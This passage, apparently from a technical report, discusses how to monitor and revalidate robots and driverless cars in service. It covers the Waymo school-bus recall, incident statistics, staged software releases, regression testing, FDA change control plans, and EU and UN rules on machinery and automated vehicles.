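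| 200 robots, day and night | 6 months | 9 hours |
| 10,000 robots, 4,000 hours a year each | 8 days | 24 minutes |

Monitoring a larger fleet gives the answer sooner but doesn't reduce the number of injuries. Whatever the fleet's size, about nine more people are injured over the 900,000 hours at the doubled rate than would have been at the old rate.

Monthly updates make the problem worse. The 200 warehouse robots would go through six software versions in the six months they need, and if only one version were dangerous, the other five would dilute its effect on the injury count. Large changes are easier to detect. An alarm set to go off at the second injury would catch a tenfold rise in injuries after about 30,000 robot-hours, or six days for this fleet.

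A fleet-wide average can also hide a problem at one site. If the injury rate doubles at one of ten equally busy sites, the fleet's rate rises by only 10%, which would take about 64 million hours to detect. The maker should therefore also count incidents at each site, although ten separate counts give ten chances of a false alarm.

A single event can disprove some claims without statistics. If a robot takes 0.7 metres to stop from full speed on a dry floor, the claim that it stops within 0.6 metres is false for that robot. Similarly, one driverless car passing a school bus while children are getting off is enough to show that something is wrong, without 900,000 hours of data.

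### The cars that passed school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign when children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off or the bus moves.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and down its other side. The television station WXIA broadcast a video of the incident that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week,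 and the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage. The district had fitted cameras to the stop arms of all its buses in 2016. By 14 November, they had filmed 19 cases of Waymo's cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year.

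Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this error before the release changed a different part of the software.

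According to the same report, Waymo's field monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in these events found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The December recall formally recorded a repair Waymo had already made.

The cameras on Austin's buses recorded the problem before Waymo's monitoring did, but the district recognised the pattern only after the news from Atlanta. The first event Waymo recorded has the same date as the Atlanta incident and may be that incident, but the recall report doesn't name the city. The report also doesn't say when in October the engineers found the cause, so it is unclear whether they found it before NHTSA opened its investigation.

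The explanation probably covers only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin's cameras alone had filmed 19 violations by then. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports another nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before 20 August must have had another cause. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (Koopman) adds that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not fit the explanation that cars stopped and then moved off too early.

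### Did the repair work?

On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed within days, but they are weak evidence against the updates because the cars were still receiving them until 17 November. On 20 November, Austin ISD demanded in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and Waymo declined.

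Later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January, five more than in mid-November, so the repair had not solved the problem. The figures do not show that it helped, either. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight violations in that period if holidays closed the schools for about three weeks of it. Even if the repair had changed nothing, a count of five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in five.

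One of these violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary federal accident investigation report, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The recalled software was supposed to keep the car from moving off on its own, but it did not keep the car from moving off after a person gave it a wrong answer.

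Investigators added another incident, from 25 March, to the same inquiry. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the 2025 repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the new investigation covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the repair. That is hard to reconcile with Austin's public count, so the agency probably either knows of incidents that the district did not publish or is leaving out some of the early ones.

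Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is true, it is much better evidence of progress than the winter figures. About 20 school weeks had passed since the end of March, and the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone, assuming the cars still met as many buses. But the improvement came months after the recall, so it probably resulted from later changes rather than the original repair.

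Waymo also maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Koopman disputes this because Austin had recorded 24 violations for a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he puts the figure for ordinary drivers at about 1 in 100. His comparison leaves out how often each car meets a school bus. If a robotaxi that works all day meets twelve times as many as a private car does, the two commit violations at the same rate per encounter. Settling the dispute would require that rate, which Waymo has the data to calculate, but in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* the company cites only "thousands" of encounters a week across the country.

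### What companies have to report

The main US reporting rule for driverless cars covers crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anything. The rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025 and applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises the conditions. The automated system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, involves a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or sets off an airbag. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report other crashes of driverless cars monthly.

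NHTSA's 2025 crash-reporting rules are looser than the previous version. Companies used to have one day to report a fatal crash, and every company had to submit at least one report a month, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Without the monthly minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that files no report had no crashes or failed to report them.

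Under the order, NHTSA learns of serious crashes quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. In the school-bus case, by contrast, the agency learned of the problem from a television report.

Crash reports miss other dangerous behaviour too. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services. That month the Secretary of Transportation also asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, weeks after NHTSA had withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles. United Nations rules on automated driving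 go further and require reports on vehicles in service.

The US has nothing this specific for robots in warehouses or homes. Employers must tell the workplace safety agency, OSHA, about a work-related death within 8 hours and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The warehouse must make these reports, not the robot's maker, and they don't have to include near misses. The maker of a home robot must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but doesn't have to report every accident. Neither agency routinely collects hours of use, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from these reports. The rules for medical devices, including surgical robots, are a better model because manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they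 happened again.

Even a duty to report near misses would leave gaps, because workers may fear blame or not think an event worth the paperwork. A maker can estimate how many are missing if it has two separate lists. Suppose that the robots log 40 near misses in a month, the workers report 20, and 10 events are on both lists. The robots caught half of the events that the workers noticed. If they also caught half of all the others, the total is

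$$\frac{40 \times 20}{10} = 80,$$

and 30 near misses are on neither list. The true number is higher if both lists mainly contain the same dramatic events.

### Test subjects who never agreed

Many of the people who bear the risk while a maker learns from incidents never agreed to it. In the calculation above, nine extra people get hurt before the maker can expect to notice a doubled injury rate. Volunteers in a medical trial agree to the risk beforehand and can leave at any time, and passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but a child stepping off a bus hasn't agreed to anything. Koopman accuses Waymo of gambling with children's lives near school buses and writes that "it is not their gamble to make". The Austin district objected similarly in its letter, refusing to let Waymo endanger students while it tried to develop a fix.

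Nobody asks pedestrians for consent before a learner driver drives on the road, so the objection can't mean that everyone near a machine must give it. Society accepts that risk with licences, speed limits and insurance in place. Waymo also argues that its cars reduce the danger overall, with one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as a human benchmark. If so, removing them could lead to more injuries. Koopman answers that a good average doesn't excuse a danger the company knows about and could avoid. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation.

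For a known fault, Koopman has the better argument, because Waymo did not have to choose between running every car and running none. The hours that the district demanded came to a third of the day and included both rush hours, so suspending service for all of them would have been a major disruption. But Koopman lists less disruptive options, such as keeping away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. Waymo has since imposed this kind of limit for other faults. When it recalled software in 2026 because cars might drive into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving after a fault involving construction zones.

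The argument is weaker for faults nobody knows about yet. Requiring a machine to have no unknown faults would keep every new machine out of use, including those that would prevent injuries. A maker can instead expose few people at first and stop quickly when something goes wrong.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, a new machine or software version starts with a small part of the fleet and spreads only if it meets conditions the maker set beforehand. The warehouse robot's next update could start on 10 of the 200 robots, which would reach 1,800 hours in about eight days if they ran day and night. If hard stops have been occurring at 5 per 1,000 hours, then under the rule calculated earlier, the maker would return to the old version at the fifteenth hard stop within those 1,800 hours. A second rule could stop the release at once if a robot touches a person or enters a closed aisle.

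The maker should write these rules down before it has any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain incidents away. It also has to decide how often to check the results. If it runs a new test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within a year is 46%. But a maker that can choose when a stage ends can wait for a week with good results.

A gradual release can miss faults that appear only in rare situations, as Waymo's rollout shows. The company dates the faulty software to 20 August but did not deploy it broadly until mid-September. If the fault would cause two violations a week once the whole fleet had it, then 5% of the cars running it for four weeks would cause 0.4 violations on average, and the chance of seeing none in that period would be about two in three. Cars on trial during the summer holidays would meet hardly any school buses.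 Early stages therefore need to include rare situations deliberately, for example by staging encounters with a school bus on a closed track.

A rule triggered by a single event would have helped more here. If Waymo had committed in advance to avoiding school buses after the first confirmed violation, it would have changed its operations in September, when its monitoring recorded one. Instead, its cars kept driving near school buses while it developed the repair, and after the repair proved insufficient.

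It also matters who can enforce the rule. Large medical trials often have an independent board that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A regulator could do this for driverless cars. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to put cars that do not meet some federal standards into commercial service. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the exemption lets the agency issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. The agency could allow each expansion only if events such as passing a stopped school bus stay within a preset limit, and require Zoox to report every such event, whether or not it ends in a crash.

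## When must a robot in service be validated again?

Before updating even the first ten robots, the maker must decide which of its old evidence still applies. It must decide this again after an accident, a repair, or a long period when nothing seems to have happened. Repeating every test each time would cost too much, and the tests a maker can afford every month will miss small losses in performance. American and European law both allow some planned changes without new approval, but these rules are hard to apply to a robot that learns while it works.

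### Dates, events and changes

A maker can tie revalidation to the calendar, to an event such as an incident, a rising number of alarms or a repair, or to a change in the software, hardware, task or site. The trigger largely determines how much needs checking:

| Trigger | Example | Robots to check | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Three months since the last site check | All robots at the site | Floor grip, lighting, radio delay |
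| Event | One robot takes 0.7 metres to stop | That robot, then others with the same brakes | Stopping distance |
| Event | A technician replaces a shoulder gearbox | The repaired robot | Accuracy and strength of the arm |
| Change | New VLA | Every robot due to receive it | Everything that relies on the VLA |
| Change | Taller racks | All robots at the site | Detection of people near the racks |

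Yang and colleagues argue for repeating a review when facts that affect the risk change, "not on an arbitrary schedule alone". They want every safety requirement to have a named owner, a threshold fixed in advance and a list of triggers that make its evidence expire. Typical triggers include a new model, sensor, calibration or gripper, a different procedure for human oversight, an incident, and a statistically significant drift in field performance. This directs effort to evidence that has become doubtful. If a technician fits a new camera badly in March, for example, a triggered review can catch the fault before an annual inspection in December.

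Triggers for revalidation work only if somebody notices them, and slow drift doesn't set any off. Yang and colleagues give the example of a building where, over two quarters, the wireless network gets worse as other devices join it, the cleaning contractor switches to a different product, and a firmware update changes how long the lift waits for a robot's signal. A duty to notify would have caught only the lift update. Somebody has to measure the network and the floor to discover the other changes, so Yang and colleagues also want scheduled checks of such conditions.

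The date of a check doesn't have to be arbitrary. Suppose that the safety case for the warehouse robot allows for a radio delay of 60 milliseconds, that the delay is now 30, and that it has never grown by more than 5 milliseconds a month at any site. At that rate, it will take at least

$$\frac{60 - 30}{5} = 6 \text{ months}$$

to reach the limit. A check every three months leaves room for one missed or faulty measurement. If the delay could jump overnight, no schedule would be frequent enough, and the robot would have to measure it continuously.

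The mix of tasks can change even if the robot and the building stay the same. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a fleet succeeds in 98% of its easiest tasks and 86% of its hardest. When the hardest tasks grow from 5% to 20% of the work, mostly in place of the easiest, overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, although the robots are no worse at any task. A monitor that tracks only sensor data may not detect this change. The maker can detect it by logging which tasks the robots do and comparing the mix with the one it tested.

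### A monthly update, step by step

The maker of the warehouse robot has trained a new version of the VLA on more types of crate. It starts with a change analysis, checking which hazards on its list have evidence that the new version affects. Yang and colleagues suggest asking whether each hazard has a safeguard that works independently of the learned controller. As the section on fallback controllers explained, the argument about collisions with the base still holds with a new VLA, but the old evidence about crates placed too close to the edge of a shelf does not. After a firmware update for the lidar, the evidence about crate placement would still hold, but the collision argument would not.

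A change analysis can miss effects that nobody thought of. Yang and colleagues imagine a camera firmware update that leaves task success at 96% but raises the 99th-percentile control cycle time from 72 to 128 milliseconds, when the deadline is 100. An engineer who considered only image quality would not have tested the timing. A short set of basic tests therefore makes sense after every change, whatever the analysis concludes.

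Regression tests follow, first on the robots' digital twins and then on real robots. They include every past incident, such as the picker who stepped out from behind a rack. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions' unsafe actions, timing and human interventions, as well as their success, separately for each kind of situation.

The new version can then run on working robots, computing commands from the live camera images while the old version moves the robot. At 6,000 tasks an hour, the fleet supplies 144,000 tasks a day without exposing anybody to the new version's mistakes. The maker learns how long the new version takes to compute, how often the monitor would have blocked it, and where its commands differ from the old version's. Some difference is normal even between identical VLAs, and the maker can measure how much to expect by running two copies of the old version side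 by side.

Silent running has a serious limitation, because the robot never carries out the new version's commands. If the new version would have approached the shelf from the left, the next image still shows the robot on the right, where the old version took it, so the maker can't tell whether the crate would have ended up safely on the shelf. The method is better suited to a network that only detects people, since whether somebody is in the picture doesn't depend on which version is driving. Two large models on one onboard computer may also slow each other down. The maker can replay recordings on another computer instead, but this reveals nothing about timing on the robot.

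If the results are good, the maker starts a staged release on a few robots, then approves the new version or rolls it back according to thresholds set beforehand. In the camera example, Yang and colleagues would restore the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration settings. Restoring only the model could leave an old VLA running with new camera firmware, a combination nobody has tested.

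### Telling 95% from 90%

Suppose that the old version completes 95% of its tasks and the maker wants to know if the new one manages only 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a version that is equally good and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. The number of trials it needs for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{(0.95 - 0.90)^2} \approx 340,$$

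where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The OpenVLA evaluation mentioned earlier managed about 25 supervised runs an hour. At that rate, the work is affordable every month for a drop of five points, but not for a drop of one:

| Success rate of the new version (old version: 95%) | Trials per version | Supervised hours for both versions |
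|---|---|---|
| 90% | 340 | 27 |
| 93% | 1,740 | 139 |
| 94% | 6,420 | 514 |
| 94.5% | 24,600 | 1,970 |

The maker needs fewer trials if both versions get exactly the same tasks, with every crate in the same place. If the outcomes then differ on only 7% of tasks, about 170 trials of each version are enough to detect the five-point drop. Matching the tasks takes careful resetting on real robots but is easy in simulation.

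Testing difficult situations separately helps even more. Yang and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that succeeds in 96% of tasks overall but only 78% in dim light with the shelf partly hidden. These conditions apply to 5% of its tasks, and it succeeds in 97% of the others. Suppose an update caused this weakness and the old version succeeded in 97% of tasks in all conditions. The maker would need more than 4,000 trials per version to detect the drop using the ordinary mix of tasks, but only about 35 per version if it tested only in the difficult conditions. However, if the maker runs 20 separate tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so it should repeat any failed comparison with new trials before rejecting the update.

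These numbers apply to task success. Dangerous failures that happen once in a million hours are too rare for trials to compare two versions, which is also why failure-free testing was hopeless.

### Losses too small to notice

Suppose every monthly update lowers task success by half a percentage point. If the maker compares each version with the previous one in 340 trials, it rejects such an update about 9% of the time, barely more often than it would reject one that left success unchanged. The chance that all twelve updates in a year pass is about one in three, in which case success falls from 95% to 89%.

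The remedy is to compare every update with the originally validated version. By the twelfth update, the difference is six points, and the same 340 trials detect it about 90% of the time. The maker has to keep the original version working and rerun it each time, because its old score was measured with newer brakes and different crates.

If an update passes unless tests find a statistically significant drop in the success rate, a maker can get more updates approved by testing less. With 25 trials of each version, the tests would miss a fall from 95% to 90% about five times in six. A better rule would require the maker to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version's success rate is at most five points below the original's. Testing less would then make an update less likely to pass. If both versions succeed 95% of the time, the update would have an 80% chance of passing with about 235 trials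 of each.

Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how far each result is from its limit. In their example, a robot may take an unsafe action in at most 1% of runs. Testers find 4 such actions in 1,500 runs at release and 10 in 2,000 later. The upper confidence bound on the rate rises from 0.61% to 0.85%, so the robot passes both times, but by a much smaller margin the second time. They caution that the difference could be due to chance, which is a reason to test further.

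A fixed set of test tasks becomes less informative with repeated use. Engineers study the failures and correct them, and after a few months a high score shows mainly that they have dealt with those 340 tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring version also inflates the score, even if nobody looks at the failures. If ten candidate versions would each complete 90% of all the tasks in the warehouse, their scores on any particular 340 still vary, and the highest score averages about 92.5%. A maker that releases the top-scoring version and quotes its score overstates its success rate by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

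New tasks every month avoid both problems, and the old ones remain useful for checking that corrected faults have not returned. Yang and colleagues want developers to add incidents to the test scenarios and also use them to improve the data and the model. If the maker uses the same recording of a falling crate for both training and testing, a pass may show only that the VLA has learned that recording. The maker could instead train on the incident and test with other crates and shelves.

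### Approval for changes not yet made

Makers of medical devices with AI have the same difficulty with frequent updates, and the US Congress created a procedure for them in December 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the maker can later make the changes in it without applying again. The device must be safe and effective without any of these changes, so a maker can't get a defective device accepted by planning to fix it later.

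FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. In an earlier edition, FDA (2024) asked for acceptance criteria fixed in advance and for test data independent of the training data, generally from different sites. In a legal alert on the current edition, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that some modifications still require a new submission.

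The procedure does not apply to warehouse robots, but a similar plan for them is easy to imagine. It might allow the maker to retrain the VLA for new crates within the same range of sizes and weights, on the same hardware and at the same speed. Each new version would have to pass 235 trials against the original and run silently for a week, with a limit on how many of its commands the monitor may block. A higher top speed, or use in a shop open to customers, would be outside the plan and need new approval.

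With such a plan, a regulator reviews one method instead of twelve products a year. The approval is only as reliable as the tests in the plan, and with 25 trials per version, almost any version would pass. The regulator also depends on the maker to carry out the tests honestly. The statute lets FDA set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

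It also guards against accumulating losses. Makers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version FDA originally authorised. This requirement is the legal counterpart of testing every update against the first validated version.

### Changes the maker did not plan

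*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU machinery law that will apply from 20 January 2027, requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". Whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must repeat the assessment. The definition is narrow, because a modification must meet several conditions. It must come after the machine's sale or first use, the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

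Applied to the warehouse robot, the definition gives results like these:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a monthly update that it planned from the start | No, even if the risk rises |
| The warehouse installs another company's VLA and has to connect a new light curtain to the safety controls | Yes, if the maker did not foresee it |
| The warehouse installs another company's VLA that drops more crates, and warning signs are enough to deal with the risk | Probably not |
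| The warehouse fits a longer arm and has to widen the base to keep the robot from tipping over | Yes, if the maker did not foresee it |

The first row appears to leave a large gap, since the updates most likely to change a learned controller come from its maker, but other duties partly fill it. If a machine changes its own behaviour, the maker's original risk assessment must cover the hazards that the maker could foresee from the machine's intended evolution. A maker with reason to believe that its machines no longer meet the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall them. The definition does not specify how precisely the maker must have planned a change. One sentence in the original documents promising "monthly improvements" might be enough, or the plan might have to be as detailed as an American change control plan. The stricter reading is more sensible, because otherwise the vaguest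 plan would exempt the most changes.

### A robot that learns on the job

If each of the 200 robots adjusts its own VLA every night based on the day's work, the fleet will have 200 different controllers within a week. Testing each one in 235 trials would mean 47,000 trials after every night of learning and occupy each robot for about eight hours.

An American-style plan could in principle cover such a robot. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance included "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically. The maker would have to automate the tests too, for example by trying each night's version on recorded scenes and on the robot's digital twin before the robot uses it. Such tests replace real trials with simulated ones, which predict success rates poorly.

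The maker could also validate the learning procedure instead of every result. It could let 60 robots learn for a month in 60 different warehouses and test each one thoroughly. If none falls below the required level, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of robots would fall below it under similar conditions, because $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$. However, that still allows for up to ten bad robots in a fleet of 200, and the result does not cover a second month of learning.

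Under the European rules, learning planned by the maker is not a substantial modification, but the regulation restricts what the robot may learn. The control system must keep the robot within a defined task and movement space, and must prevent any change to its settings or rules during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation. On a strict reading, that could rule out nightly changes to any VLA if a mistake might make the robot drop a crate on someone's foot. Makers will probably argue that fixed limits outside the VLA, such as the speed monitor and a maximum load, keep its changes from becoming hazardous. This argument is convincing for collisions with the base but not for crates at the edge of a shelf, because no such limit covers them.

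Responsibility is harder to settle when a robot learns something that nobody planned. Suppose the pickers' demonstrations teach it to carry two crates at once, and it now needs a wider base to stay upright. This appears to meet the definition of a substantial modification, but the regulation places the duties on whoever made the modification. The maker could blame the warehouse, whose staff taught the robot, and the warehouse could blame the maker for selling a robot that could learn this. They can avoid the dispute if the robots only collect data during the day and the maker trains one new version centrally every month. Improvements then arrive up to a month later, but each robot runs a tested version.

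## What do laws and standards require?

If a robot learns on its own to carry two crates and tips over, a court or regulator decides who is responsible, under rules that differ widely between countries. European law requires makers to gather evidence before they sell a machine. American federal law lets car makers certify their own vehicles and has no workplace safety standard specifically for robots. New United Nations rules for driverless vehicles require evidence before approval and monitoring afterwards.

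### Europe's machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the machinery law that defines substantial modifications, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the warehouse robot but not road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. The maker must complete the classical sequence of risk assessment, risk reduction and conformity assessment before selling the first robot.

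Some of the requirements are hard for a learned controller to meet. Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A VLA that drops one crate in ten thousand would struggle to meet either one. The maker could fit a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails, but the VLA could still open it at the wrong moment. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation only requires the maker to come as close to it as possible.

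For most machines, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. However, the maker must involve a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same applies to machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve and supervise the maker's quality system, or check every unit.

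Whether a network needs outside assessment therefore depends on what it does, not its size. A network a thousandth the size of the VLA performs a safety function if it detects people and triggers the brakes, so it may need assessment by a notified body. The VLA has billions of weights but does not perform a safety function as long as the maker relies on the lidar rule to protect people, so it can reach the market on the maker's own assessment. This is reasonable for collisions with the base but harder to defend for badly placed crates, which the lidar rule does not cover.

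The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a website on product standards, argues that the term includes networks that stopped learning before they were sold, because their behaviour in use is just as hard to predict. The regulation's wording seems to exclude such networks, since it refers to a machine's "learning phase" and says makers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Under this narrower meaning, a person detector that is built into the robot and no longer learns would not need assessment by a notified body, although it is no easier to verify than one that still learns.

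A learned detector sold as a separate product would probably need outside assessment under either meaning. Makers of devices that detect people may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (standards officially recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standards on AI are available under this regulation yet, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

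### Makers, integrators and warehouses

A company that sells a robot arm without a gripper or a specific application may be supplying "partly completed machinery". If so, it provides assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation instead of a CE mark. The integrator, the company that combines the arm with a base, a gripper and software, counts as the manufacturer of the finished robot and has to assess it as a whole. A warehouse that builds a robot for its own use is also a manufacturer.

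A warehouse that buys a finished robot has duties as an employer under a 2009 EU directive on work equipment. It must have equipment inspected after installation if safety depends on how it was installed, at intervals if deterioration could make it dangerous, and after events such as accidents or modifications. The duty to inspect would cover the worn brakes from the earlier examples, but the directive was not written with monthly software updates in mind.

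The machinery law requires little active monitoring from the maker after the sale. The maker must test samples of machines already on the market when the risk warrants it, and keep a register of complaints if necessary. If its robots are dangerous, it must correct or recall them and immediately inform the authorities.

The law also requires the robot's control system to log each version of the safety software installed after the sale and to keep each entry for five years. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, the system must also record data on the safety software's decisions and keep them for a year. These records are only for demonstrating the maker's compliance when an authority asks. The law does not require anyone to search them for a rising number of hard stops.

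National market surveillance authorities can order a maker to correct a dangerous robot. If the maker does not, they must restrict the robot's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. They can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but still endangers people. To check compliance, they may ask for the source code, though for a vision-language-action (VLA) model this would show how the network is built but not what it has learned.

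### What moved out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the monitoring duty that the machinery law lacks. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and to report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but in July 2026 the EU changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus simplification package. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to machinery, such as those on classification and real-world testing.

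The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, they must reflect requirements including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

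The argument for the change is that two laws covered the same component. A camera system that detects people for a robot could have needed one conformity assessment under the AI Act and another as part of the machine. EUROGIP expects one assessment to be enough now, in principle. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the machinery rules are to ensure an equivalent level of health and safety.

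In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that workers have lost directly applicable duties in exchange for rules that nobody has written yet. It imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Until the new rules exist, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. ETUC argues that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

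ETUC also points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The European Union confirms in the preamble to the new regulation that makers could include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The change was therefore not the only way to prevent two assessments, although a single law is probably easier for a small maker to follow.

The complaint about a two-year gap is weaker, because the same package postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products by one year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Those duties would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed under the AI Act. From January 2027, the machinery law will also require some of the records missing from the forklift example, if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the maker only has to show them to the authorities, so the driver and the safety representative may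 never see them.

ETUC is more convincing about the content of the new rules. Until they apply, a robot maker has no general duty to study how its AI performs in service. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans under the AI Act by 2 September 2027, which a robot maker could follow but would not have to.

The monitoring duty may have a gap even after 2028, because the delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A warehouse robot with a VLA and a conventional lidar stop probably does not need one, so its maker might never have to monitor how the VLA places crates.

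### UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as Japan and EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries without such a system, including the United States and Canada, and takes effect only through national law.

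The maker has to produce most of its evidence before approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a safety management system, a safety case for the whole driving task, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests. The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must cover the full life cycle, and makers must have it audited, according to UN News (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes the required level of safety as at least that of a competent and careful human driver.

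The rules set no single numerical measure of safety, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). This approach suits systems that no practical test can prove safe, but it makes the approval authority's job harder because judging a safety case takes more expertise than reading a test result.

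Simulation counts as evidence only if the maker shows that its simulation tools are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require makers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. An authority needs this information because a simulator that ranks controllers correctly may still give the wrong failure rates, as the experiments with digital twins showed.

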